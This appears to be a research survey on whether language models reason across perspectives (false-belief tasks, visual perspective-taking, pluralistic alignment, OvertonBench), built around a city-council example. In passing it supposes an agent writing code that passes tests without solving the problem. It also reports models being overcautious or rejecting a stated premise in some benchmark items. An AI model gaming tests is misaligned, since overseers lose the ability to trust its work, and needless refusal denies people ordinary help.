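# Can AI systems reason across multiple perspectives, and how can it be measured?

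## What does it mean to reason across perspectives?

Reasoning across perspectives means working out how a situation looks from positions other than one's own, then combining those views to answer a question or make a decision. Mediators, judges and town planners do this in their work, and most people do some of it every day. AI researchers want to know whether language models, which are AI systems trained to continue text, can do it too. The term covers chatbots and models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

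A perspective is what a situation looks like from one position, given what the person there sees, knows, values and takes for granted. A viewpoint is narrower. It is a stance on a disputed question that some group of people holds. A shopkeeper has a perspective on the street outside even if she has no opinion about traffic policy. A cyclist and a café owner can share the viewpoint that the street should be closed to cars, but for different reasons.

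### One city, five tasks

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use an example that is easy to build on: should a city expand its car-free streets? They give three positions (expand broadly, expand with exemptions, keep current access) and invent shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent for them. Put some people into this city, and suppose that the council turns to a language model for help. It could set the model at least five tasks:

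- Say what one shopkeeper knows and wants. Her supplier's van comes at nine. She has not heard that the draft plan lets vans in until ten, so she expects to lose her deliveries, although the plan would not stop them.
- List the positions that residents hold, leaving out none that has real support.
- Answer the question as a resident with limited mobility would answer it.
- Predict what share of residents holds each position.
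- Recommend a decision that takes all of this into account.

Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. A model may predict correctly that half the city wants broad expansion and still get the shopkeeper's expectations wrong. It may write a moving letter in the voice of a wheelchair user that few wheelchair users would sign. It may also list every position without reaching a recommendation. So whether AI can reason across perspectives depends on which task is meant.

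### Perspective-taking and theory of mind

The shopkeeper task calls for perspective-taking, which means working out how things look to someone else while keeping that separate from one's own view. A model that has the draft plan in its input must therefore leave the ten o'clock rule out of its account of the shopkeeper's view. Otherwise it will predict that she is relaxed about the plan, when in fact she is writing to the newspaper.

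Theory of mind is the broader ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Premack and Woodruff (1978), who discussed it in connection with chimpanzees, chose the word "theory" because mental states can't be observed directly and inferences about them yield predictions. For example, we can't see the shopkeeper's belief about her deliveries, but we can predict the letter by inferring that belief.

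Psychologists do not fully agree on these terms. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) brought together researchers from several disciplines to agree on a common vocabulary. Of this panel, 82.5 per cent accepted a definition of perspective-taking as representing others' mental states by adopting their perspective, but no definition had unanimous support. The panel recommended "mentalizing" for the general ability to attribute mental states, reserving "theory of mind" for the everyday psychological knowledge people use to do this. Research on language models mostly still uses "theory of mind" in the older, broader sense. Cole, Millett and colleagues (2020) made a more basic criticism in *Perspective-Taking*, that after sixty years of research there was still no formal description of what representing another's viewpoint means.

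For language models, there is at least a procedure, a prompting method called SimToM that Wilf and colleagues introduced in 2024. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) describes an adapted version. The method first prompts the model to extract only the facts that the relevant characters can observe or infer, without answering yet. A second prompt then returns these notes with the question and tells the model to answer from the notes alone. The rationale is that models often go wrong by reasoning from everything the story reveals. For the shopkeeper, the notes should contain the nine o'clock van and omit the ten o'clock rule. However, the adapted version keeps the full story in the second prompt, so the model can still use the rule.

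### Role-play

Answering as the resident with limited mobility would is role-play, which differs from perspective-taking. *A Matter of Perspective(s)* (Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by grammatical person. Perspective-taking uses the third person to imagine what someone else is thinking, as in "She probably worries about the walk from the bus stop." Role-play uses the first person, as in "I can't walk that far from the bus stop."

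Whether a prompt is written in the second or third person can change a model's answer. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compares models' ratings of emotional situations under two openings, "Imagine you are a person who" and "Consider a person who". The overall structure of the ratings stayed similar, but a few models rated distressing situations as less effortful, less unpleasant and less unfair in the third person. With one of those models, a council that asked about the resident might get a milder account of her walk than a council that asked the model to imagine being her.

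*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a language model plays a character by taking a description of the character and the conversation so far, and generating a continuation that is plausible given the novels, interviews and biographies in its training text. The model does not commit to one definite character in advance, which the paper illustrates with the game of twenty questions. If a user asks a model to think of an object, plays the game, has the model reveal the object, and then regenerates that last reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well.

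The resident is presumably like the object. A one-line description fits thousands of people, and each run of the model can produce another of them. (Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden monologue would let a model write the object down at the start. Models that reason in writing before they answer now have a place to do this.)

People often work out what someone else thinks by imagining themselves in that person's place, which sounds like first-person reasoning, so pronouns don't neatly separate the kinds of perspective taking that psychology describes. *Comparing two types of perspective taking as strategies for detecting distress* describes the psychologist Batson's distinction between "imagine-self", which is picturing yourself in the other person's situation, and "imagine-other", which is picturing what that person thinks and feels there without assuming they react as you would.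 A council officer who pictures himself in a wheelchair may conclude that ramps matter most, when a resident who uses one cares more about where a taxi can stop. A more useful test is probably whether the reasoner keeps its own view separate from the other person's, whichever pronoun it uses.

People who sincerely try to take someone else's perspective may still get it wrong. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) reported 25 experiments on whether telling people to adopt another person's perspective makes them better at judging what that person thinks or feels. About two thirds of the 336 people they surveyed beforehand expected that it would. The experiments showed no consistent improvement, and if anything accuracy fell. The instruction made people rely less on their own view, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate. Talking to the other person did improve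 accuracy. The participants were human, so the results do not automatically carry over to language models. But a model's portrait of the resident, however convincing, is also evidence about her only if someone has checked it against what such residents say.

### Three kinds of pluralism

The remaining tasks in the city, apart from the recommendation, concern groups of people and what they think. The standard vocabulary for these tasks comes from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Sorensen and colleagues objected that the usual methods fit a model to averaged human preferences and so treat disagreement as noise. They proposed three ways a model could be pluralistic instead.

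Overton pluralism means that a single response presents the whole range of reasonable viewpoints on a question. (In political science, the "Overton window" is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with it. It is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The window $W(x)$ is the set of all reasonable answers to a question $x$, and a model is Overton-pluralistic if it outputs all of $W(x)$. In the streets example, it would have to present all three positions. The window depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", and Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a badly drawn window leads to false balance.

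Steerable pluralism means that the model answers faithfully from a perspective it is told to adopt. Formally, the model takes the question $x$ and an attribute $a$, such as a value, a school of thought or a group, and its response must be consistent with $a$ or follow from it. The kind of attribute the council picks affects how many answers can be faithful. "Give priority to access for people with limited mobility" is a value, and perhaps only one or two answers are faithful to it. "Answer as people with limited mobility would" names a population whose members disagree with each other, so a model that gives the same answer for all of them stereotypes the group.

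Distributional pluralism means that the model's answers occur in the same proportions as in a stated population. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, $P_H$ is the share of humans who give it, and $g$ is the group in question. Over a thousand runs, a distributionally pluralistic model of the city would favour broad expansion in about 500. This is slightly different from the council's forecasting task, since a model could state the figures 50, 30 and 20 correctly and still give "expand broadly" every time someone asked for its own answer.

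These conditions are meaningful only once someone specifies whose views count. The reference population is the group whose actual views are used to judge whether a model has represented a viewpoint correctly, and choosing a different population can reverse that judgement. Wu and Bodhwani show this with a small calculation that also applies to the streets example. Suppose that drivers and non-drivers each make up half the city, and that 20 per cent of drivers and 80 per cent of non-drivers favour expansion. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50 per cent support overall. Its total variation distance from the truth (the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other) is zero for the city but 0.6 for each group. The model's citywide forecast is therefore exactly right, but it would mislead a council that wants to know who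 will be angry.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that the whole scheme pays too little attention to how values are socially organised and contested. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, the paper treats a distribution of opinion as a field shaped by power, position and institutions. This seems right, since a shopkeepers' association with a lawyer and a few scattered tenants without cars may have equal shares in a survey but very unequal chances of being heard. But the three kinds of pluralism define ways to represent disagreement, and the council would still have to make its decision even if the representation were perfect.

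### Metacognition

To make that decision well, a reasoner has to check whether it has heard from the right people, and judge how sure it should be and when to stop. Monitoring and adjusting one's own reasoning in this way is called metacognition. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) introduced the model that most later work uses, which divides thinking into two levels. The object level does the task, such as learning a list of words, and the meta level holds a model of how the object level is doing. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level, which uses control to start, continue, change or stop what the object level is doing.

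Monitoring can guide control even when it is badly wrong. Nelson and Narens describe students instructed to study each item until they were certain of recalling it. The students stopped when they judged that they were ready, but recalled 49 per cent of the items on the later test. A common measure of such failure is calibration, the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of its forecasts about the city 90 per cent confidence, nine in ten should come true.

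*Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research on language models and finds no agreed definition of metacognition. Many papers use the term when a model simply reviews and revises its answer, which only loosely fits the psychological concept.

### Wisdom and the six perspectival strategies

Calibration works where there is a fact to check against, and the question of whether the city *should* close more streets has no such fact. *Imagining and building wise machines*, a 2026 opinion piece by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, considers this sort of problem. It treats wisdom as a set of abilities for managing intractable problems, meaning those that do not yield to analytic techniques such as optimisation.

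Problems become intractable in several ways, and the streets have a few of them. Cleaner air and a disabled resident's access to her own front door have no common scale, so the values are incommensurable. Living on a car-free street may change what people want from a street, which makes the choice transformative. Shopping habits shift while the council deliberates, and nobody can list everything that might happen to the high street in ten years. (Johnson and colleagues add problems that lie far outside past experience, chaotic ones, and ones where the best answer would take infeasible amounts of computation.)

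On this account, people deal with such problems using strategies at two levels. Object-level strategies produce candidate answers. They include heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "avoid the worst case"; narratives, in which a person builds a causal story of what would happen, perhaps by analogy with another town; and formal procedures, such as a traffic model. These strategies can produce conflicting answers, lack necessary information, or stop working when conditions change. People use metacognitive strategies to manage them by seeking out inputs, resolving conflicts and checking whether the outcome is plausible.

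Johnson and colleagues single out six of these, which they group under the name perspectival metacognition. It is the part of metacognition that coordinates several, perhaps incompatible, perspectives:

- Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does and does not know.
- Scenario flexibility means considering the different ways in which a situation could unfold.
- Context adaptability means identifying what makes a situation like or unlike others.
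- Epistemic deference is willingness to defer to someone else's expertise.
- Perspective seeking means drawing on several perspectives.
- Viewpoint balancing means recognising and integrating interests that conflict.

Their main illustration is Daphne, a world-class cardiologist. She realises she does not understand a patient's symptoms (intellectual humility). She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking). She considers whether something unusual about the patient makes her colleague's expertise less relevant (context adaptability), and in the end she adopts his view (epistemic deference).

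The example shows well how the strategies link up, but it is easier than the streets case in one respect. Daphne has a reason to defer to her colleague, because he knows things about the patient that she does not. A council can likewise defer to an engineer about congestion and to a wheelchair user about which kerbs are passable, but it is much less clear whom it should defer to about how much access matters compared with air quality. For that question it has to rely mostly on viewpoint balancing, which is the hardest of the six strategies to specify because "integrating" interests can mean anything from a fair compromise to splitting the difference.

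The list comes from research on humans. The Berlin Wisdom Model defines wisdom as expertise in important and difficult matters of life, with sensitivity to context, plural values and uncertainty. The MORE Life Experience Model emphasizes the psychological resources people develop to cope with life's challenges, including openness to other perspectives. In Balance Theory, wise people weigh their own interests, other people's and society's, over the short and long term, for the common good. More recent consensus models try to combine these theories, and Johnson and colleagues draw their list from the skills those models share. It is an assumption that the same skills occur together in a machine, since a model could be excellent at seeking perspectives but very poor at knowing when to defer.

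Johnson and colleagues believe that perspectival metacognition is the weak point of current AI, and they expect wiser systems to be safer and more cooperative. Whether they are right depends on three questions. The first is whether models can do these things, from tracking the shopkeeper's belief to recommending a plan. The second is whether the tests show that they can. Most evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The scorer is often a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, and it may give high marks to an essay about car-free streets because the essay sounds balanced. The third question is what the ability is good for, such as whether a council that used such a model would get more accurate forecasts, a truer picture of the dispute, or streets that serve their residents.

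## Can models keep track of what someone else sees, knows and believes?

The first of the council's five tasks was to say what one shopkeeper knows. Psychologists' standard test of this ability is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner published in 1983, originally for children. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) gives a version about two sisters. Sally puts a sandwich on the table where Anne can see it, then leaves the room. Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. The test-taker must say where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it when she comes back.

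A reader who reasons about Sally keeps track of both what is in the room and what Sally has seen of it. When Anne moves the sandwich from the table to under the couch, Sally doesn't see it happen, so the reader updates only the sandwich's location and still expects Sally to look on the table.

Passing this test once proves little, because a program that always names the first place in the story would also pass, without keeping any record of Sally. Hu and colleagues make a similar point about self-recognition, which psychologists test by putting a red dot on an animal's forehead and watching whether the animal touches the dot when it sees itself in a mirror. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't show that it recognises itself.

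A model can also answer the question correctly but be wrong about other beliefs in the story. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who puts a ball in a box and moves it to a basket after Bob has left. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but when asked to spell out everyone's beliefs, it writes that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob can't think that, because he doesn't know she moved it.

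### Early scores and altered stories

The debate about language models grew quickly after Kosinski tested them on forty new false-belief tasks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that he had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write the tasks by hand, so that models could not have memorised the answers. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the classic tasks do not measure it.

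*ToMBench* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) broadened the test to hints, persuasion, tactless remarks and other social situations. It has 2,860 multiple-choice questions covering eight tasks and 31 abilities. The best model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, averaged 75.3 per cent across the tasks, against 85.4 per cent for graduate students. However, GPT-4 scored higher than the students on the false-belief questions. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the stories, which follow a strict template (somebody moves something while somebody else is away) that appears many times in training data.

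If models had learned the template, small changes to it should cause errors. In 2023 Ullman tested this with a story about a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In the standard version, the character reads the label and forms a false belief. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 often still answered as if she believed the label. One counterargument is that the models had learned about the world only from text and had never seen a transparent bag, so the failure may have more to do with understanding transparency than with reasoning about beliefs.

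People are less reliable on such stories than Ullman's argument assumes. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2 with a total of 1,907 people. All the models and nearly all the people solved the standard false-belief stories. GPT models did badly on altered versions, as Ullman had found, but a group of 757 people also failed half of the alterations. An error on a story about a transparent bag is therefore weak evidence that a model or person lacks theory of mind.

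GPT-4 matched or beat people on irony, hints and strange stories, and fell behind only on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 replied that the story did not make this clear, but the expected answer is no. When Strachan and colleagues asked instead whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 got every item right. LLaMA2 outscored people on the original question, apparently because it tended to say that characters were ignorant whether they were or not.

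### Who knew what, and when

Bawatneh and colleagues gave models 895 stories from ToMBench and asked them to list every character's relevant beliefs. A model judge compared each list with a reference list. The F1 score combines the share of listed beliefs that are correct with the share of reference beliefs that the model found. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 61.6 per cent, but it correctly answered 80.7 per cent of the ordinary questions about the same stories. Gemma-3 27B ranked second of nine models at listing beliefs and last at answering questions, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

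The models were better at extracting what had happened than at working out which characters knew it. A second test gave the models the beliefs and asked them to label each one. GPT-5 correctly labelled how deeply a belief was nested ("Bob thinks that Alice thinks") 95 per cent of the time, but was right only 67 per cent of the time about whether the information was private, shared or public. The F1 scores should be treated with caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists, and it had scored only 72.9 per cent when compared with lists by human annotators. Using a different model as the judge also raised scores by 14 to 19 points, though it barely changed the ranking.

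Beliefs also change during a conversation. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) give the example of Alex, who assumes that a restaurant takes same-day bookings until the manager mentions the 24-hour rule. Six models averaged 63.9 per cent on questions about a person's current belief and 27.7 per cent on questions about the earlier one, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The two smallest models scored 12.1 and 15.6 per cent on the earlier belief. Scores that far below chance suggest that these models often chose a particular wrong option, presumably the updated belief.

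This matters for the council whenever a shopkeeper asks why she was angry last week. But the strongest of these models was LLaMA 3.3-70B, from 2024, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test people on the same questions.

FANToM, a benchmark that Kim and colleagues published in 2023, tests models on small talk among several people, some of whom miss part of the conversation because they leave or join late. The questions ask what an absent person believes, who could answer a factual question, and who has access to a piece of information. The strictest score gives credit only if a model answers every question about the missed information correctly. People score 87.5 on this measure, and GPT-4 scored 12.3 in 2023. In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4, while Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. The rerun used a different grading method,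 so the comparison with 2023 is rough, but the grading change alone is unlikely to explain a gain of fifty points. Models still did worse when they had to list everyone who knew a fact than when they chose between two descriptions of one person's belief.

### What others see, and how it looks to them

Visual perspective-taking has two levels. Level 1 is working out *whether* another person can see something, and level 2 is working out *how* it looks from where they are. If a 6 is painted on a loading bay, judging whether a driver can see it is level 1, and judging that it looks like a 9 to a driver arriving from the other end is level 2. Children master level 1 first. Adults make level 1 judgements quickly by following a line of sight, but level 2 takes effort because they have to suppress their own view and mentally rotate the scene.

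A model that fails such a question may have misread the picture. To separate the possible causes, Góral, Ziarko and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Recognition*, photographed toy-brick figures, each with one object, in 144 arrangements and asked seven questions about each picture. GPT-4o, the best of nine models at perspective-taking, made no errors about what was in the scene. It correctly gave the object's compass direction from the figure 98.6 per cent of the time, but the direction the figure was facing only 72.9 per cent of the time. It scored 87.5 per cent on whether the figure could see the object (level 1) and 59.0 per cent on where the object was from the figure's point of view (level 2). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56.2 and 35.1 per cent on these two questions. Part of the drop on the perspective questions must come from misreading which way the figure is facing, although Góral and colleagues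 found that getting the direction right did not guarantee a correct answer about the view.

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four OpenAI models on two tasks from human psychology. In the Rotating Figure Task, the model views a room from above, where a person stands near a symbol on the floor, such as a 6. The person's viewpoint may match the model's, oppose it or fall anywhere in between. An arrow marks the person's line of sight, because the models had struggled in pilot tests to tell which way the person was looking. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the angle between the two viewpoints.

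| Question and model | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person see the symbol? (o4-mini) | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| What symbol does the person see? (o4-mini) | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| What symbol does the person see? (GPT-4o-mini) | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores are what one would expect from a model that reports its own view, which is right when the two viewpoints coincide and wrong when they are opposed. Oddly, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, did best when the person was facing nearly the opposite way and worst at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues suspect it uses a mirroring rule, such as "if the person faces me, turn 6 into 9 and swap left and right", which works at 180 degrees but not at 90.

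In the Director Task, the model and a "director" are on opposite sides of a four-by-four grid of objects. Some cells have closed backs, so only the model can see what is in them. If the director asks for the smallest star, the model has to ignore a smaller one that the director can't see. When requests picked out an object by its position, the stronger reasoning model, o3, chose correctly 97 per cent of the time if no hidden object fitted the description, but only 37 per cent if one did. Swapping the director's left and right lowered o3's accuracy much less, from 85 to 77 per cent, but lowered o4-mini's from 76 to 11. A version of the grid made of text characters gave similar results, so poor vision can't fully explain the errors. Adults also make mistakes on this task, which Keysar and colleagues used in 2003 to study the limits of adults' theory of mind.

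The largest visual study is *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested 103 openly available models. Each picture shows a card printed with a string such as "81" and a toy monkey on the far side. The model has to say what the monkey sees, which is the string turned upside down, "18". One of the four options is always the string as it appears in the picture. The models chose that option 76 per cent of the time and the correct answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent that guessing would achieve.

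Wang and colleagues then tested 24 of the models on each part of the task separately. The models scored 90.4 per cent on judging whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's, 26.1 per cent on rotating the string with no monkey involved, and 10.3 per cent on the full task. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have the component abilities but cannot combine them. That fits the best models, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which always recognised that the views differed and rotated half the strings correctly, but solved only a third of the full tasks. A simpler explanation for the average model is that it usually can't rotate strings, so it falls back on the camera's view.

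The picture also has a problem. The paper describes the card as upright, with the monkey facing its back. If that is literally correct, the monkey would see the blank back of the card, or at best a mirror image. The card would look upside down to the monkey only if it lay flat between the monkey and the camera.

The gap between models and people is smaller in ordinary speech. In *Using Perspectival Words Is Harder Than Vocabulary Words for Humans*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed people and models a boy and a girl on opposite sides of a table and asked which words one of them would use about an object. People chose correctly between "mine" and "yours" 93 per cent of the time, and the best of seven models did so 85.7 per cent of the time. For "this one" and "that one", which also depend on distance from the speaker, the figures were 83 and 70.2 per cent. Instructions that pointed out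 who was speaking and who owned what nearly closed the gap for "mine" and "yours", but a large gap remained for "this" and "that".

### Filtering out what the character doesn't know

In many of these errors, the model answers a question about someone using information that person doesn't have. In the card test, that information is the camera's view, and in a story it is everything the narrator has revealed. *Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the second case. A woman making a customer's latte fills a cup with whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man swaps it for oat milk, and she then adds cinnamon. She believes the customer got whole milk with cinnamon, but when asked what she believes, models that reasoned step by step through the full story often answered oat milk with cinnamon, which is what the customer actually received.

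SimToM, the two-prompt method described earlier, has the model pick out what the woman knows before it answers. In the original version by Wilf and colleagues, unlike the adapted one, the second prompt leaves out the full story, so the oat milk can't mislead the model. On the false-belief questions in the ToMi benchmark, SimToM raised GPT-4's score from 25.5 to 87.75 per cent, compared with 74.25 per cent for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. GPT-3.5's score rose from 67.25 to 81 per cent. On a second benchmark, GPT-4 was already near the top and gained almost nothing.

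Asking GPT-3.5 to do both steps in one prompt helped much less. When people wrote the filtered stories instead, the models came close to solving the benchmarks. This suggests that the models could usually answer once they had the right facts, and that much of the difficulty was in selecting them. GPT-5's poor score on who shares which information is consistent with this.

### Giving other agents what they need

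Models now have to do the same filtering in practical work. In many current systems, one model divides a task among several agents, which are copies of it or other models, and writes their instructions. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model gives each agent the information it needs and nothing else. In a software project, for example, a reviewer might get private tests that the coder must not see, because the coder could otherwise write a program that passes those tests without solving the problem.

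Each of the benchmark's 110 scenarios lists two to six roles and 7 to 13 shuffled pieces of information. One piece is a decoy, such as a tip on formatting prompts, which may help the model writing the instructions but is useless to the agents receiving them. The model either assigns the pieces to roles or writes the instructions, and it passes only if every role gets exactly the right pieces.

Across 33 commercial models, the average pass rate was 17.2 per cent. GPT-5.5 reached 62.0 per cent, far ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro (32.0), Claude Fable 5 (31.4) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (21.8). When assigning pieces, GPT-5.5 almost never gave an agent the decoy, but about once in every two scenarios it gave an agent a piece that agent should not have had. The average model did so more than twice per scenario. Models also left out shared background that several agents needed.

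Under an all-or-nothing rule, a model can have a low pass rate even if most of its assignments were right. Extra information does not always show that a model misjudged an agent's perspective, since a cautious manager might also over-inform people. That explanation is weaker here because the prompt tells the model to include only what each role needs, but what a role needs is still a matter of judgement. The five-person team behind the benchmark wrote and checked the answer key, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether outsiders would agree with it.

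### Shortcuts, or an ability that fails under load?

Researchers disagree about what these errors show. Some think models match surface patterns and fail when the pattern changes. Others think models have a real ability that breaks down when a task requires too much at once. Hu and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind, which can mean giving the same answers as people or computing them in the same way. Similarly, asking whether a model can multiply could mean asking whether its answers are right, or whether it uses the method taught at school instead of a stored table. Most of the positive evidence on theory of mind concerns answers, while most of the negative evidence comes from altered stories designed to reveal the method.

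The two views make different predictions. If models are overloaded, errors should increase as a task combines more demands and decrease when someone splits it into steps. The text results mostly fit this. SimToM works much better as two prompts than as one, and PerspectiveGap scenarios tend to get harder as roles are added. One result from OmniToM fits less well, since models labelled beliefs about other people's beliefs slightly more accurately than simple beliefs. If models use shortcuts, errors should appear wherever the shortcut gives the wrong answer, even when the task is no harder there. In the Rotating Figure Task, o4-mini did better at a half-turn than at a right angle, even though a half-turn is the largest rotation and people take longer as the angle grows. Overload therefore probably explains much of the trouble with text, and shortcuts much of the trouble with pictures, though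 nearly all the visual evidence comes from models of 2024 and 2025.

Games provide a different kind of evidence, because a model can't pass them by recognising a familiar story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models and people play repeatedly against computer opponents. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. The employer adapts to the employee's expectations, so the employee has to anticipate how each choice will affect the employer's next one. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. In a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned at three different depths. GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to match theirs and outperformed people.

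Asking weaker models to predict the opponent's move before choosing their own also raised their earnings. Gemini 2.0 Flash earned more even though its predictions were worse than a coin toss, so higher earnings don't by themselves show that the models began to reason about the opponent. Some of the gain may have come from being less predictable, since players who switched moves more often tended to earn more. GPT-5's results are stronger evidence of reasoning about the opponent, because it adapted to opponents with different depths of reasoning without being asked to predict their moves. Still, anticipating an opponent's next move is a narrower skill than knowing what a shopkeeper has and hasn't heard about a draft plan.

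Some answers marked wrong may not be errors. In one FANToM conversation, Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, Nina arrives and says she is back, and Collin greets her as Elena. The test question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The expected answer is no, because Nina wasn't there when he explained it. The model answered yes, which is at least as good a reading, because Collin seems to have mistaken Nina for Elena. GPT-4's refusal to say whether Lisa knew about the curtains is also defensible, if overcautious. In the toy-brick test, Claude 3 Sonnet lost marks on 39 of the 144 pictures for objecting that a toy figure cannot really see, although the question told it to assume that the figure could.

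A fairer test would ask the model who was present and who heard what, and then check whether its answer follows from that account. The model's answer in Collin's case would no longer count as a mistake, but some of its other answers still would. In another FANToM conversation, Josue describes volunteering in a village in Ecuador, and Nathaniel joins only afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 answered as though Nathaniel had heard the story.

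## Do models present the full range of views people hold?

The council's second task, listing every position with real support among residents, requires Overton pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues defined a set of reasonable answers, $W(x)$, but it can't be used as a test until someone determines which answers belong in it. If a researcher wrote the list, the test would measure whether models agree with that researcher.

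Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, got the list from the public instead. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, gives an answer credit for each view whose holders feel that the answer represents them. For a model $M$ and a question $x$,

$$\text{Coverage}(M,x)=\frac{1}{|W(x)|}\sum_{y\in W(x)}\mathbf{1}\{y\in M(x)\},$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the answer $M(x)$ covers view $y$ and 0 if it doesn't. The OvertonScore is the average coverage over $n$ questions:

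$$\text{OvertonScore}(M,X)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Coverage}(M,x_i).$$

A score of 1 would mean that every answer covered every view.

### How OvertonBench finds the views

The benchmark has 60 questions. Fifteen are politically charged, on topics such as tariffs and the death penalty, and 45 concern everyday values, such as "Is piracy theft?" The 1,208 participants were recruited to match the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Participants wrote a short statement of their view, then rated how well answers from eight models represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted agree, disagree or neutral on at least ten statements by other participants.

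An algorithm adapted from Polis, an online system for large public discussions, groups people who vote alike and chooses the number of groups that best separates them, so nobody has to decide in advance which views exist. Two residents who both want car-free streets could land in different groups if they reject each other's reasons. A view counts as covered when the people in its group rate the answer at least 4 ("mostly represented") on average.

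Participants approved 85 per cent of the statements written by members of their own group and 49 per cent of those written by outsiders. This is weaker evidence that the groups are real than Poole-Dayan and colleagues take it to be, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same votes, which guarantees some agreement within them.

The question on gun control, which divided participants into six groups, shows how the scoring works. Suppose an answer satisfies two of them: people who want stricter laws (about 61 per cent of participants) and people who accept some regulation but affirm the constitutional right to bear arms (about 5 per cent). Its coverage is 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version counts each group by its share of participants, which gives about 0.66. OpenAI's o4-mini earned these scores on this question, and the other seven models scored zero.

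### What the eight models covered

All eight models date from late 2024 or early 2025. Their scores, adjusted for differences between questions, ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. Only Gemma differed reliably from the average, so the order of the other seven means little. The table compares these scores with some reference points.

| | Every view counts equally | Views weighted by number of holders |
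|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek V3 (highest) | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| Covering one view per question (the largest, if weighted) | 0.169 | 0.524 |
| Best answers of all eight models pooled | 0.687 | 0.768 |

The pooled score counts a view as covered if any of the eight answers included it, so even a reader who consulted every model would have missed nearly a third of the views.

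The ranking of models depends on the topic. On the political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last. On the everyday questions, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second to last. Models that people perceive as more politically neutral tended to cover fewer views on the political questions.

The weighted scores are the strangest result, because a model that satisfied only the largest group on every question would score 0.524, and seven of the eight models scored lower. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings may be noisier in large groups, which makes the threshold harder to reach, since people who share a view may still disagree about whether an answer represents it. Disagreement is a more convincing explanation than noise, because an average over many people is usually steadier than an average over a few. The threshold is an average of 4 out of 5, so a minority of low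 ratings can keep a group below it. If ten members of a group of 36 give an answer a 2, the other 26 have to average almost 4.8, while a group of one needs only a single rating of 4.

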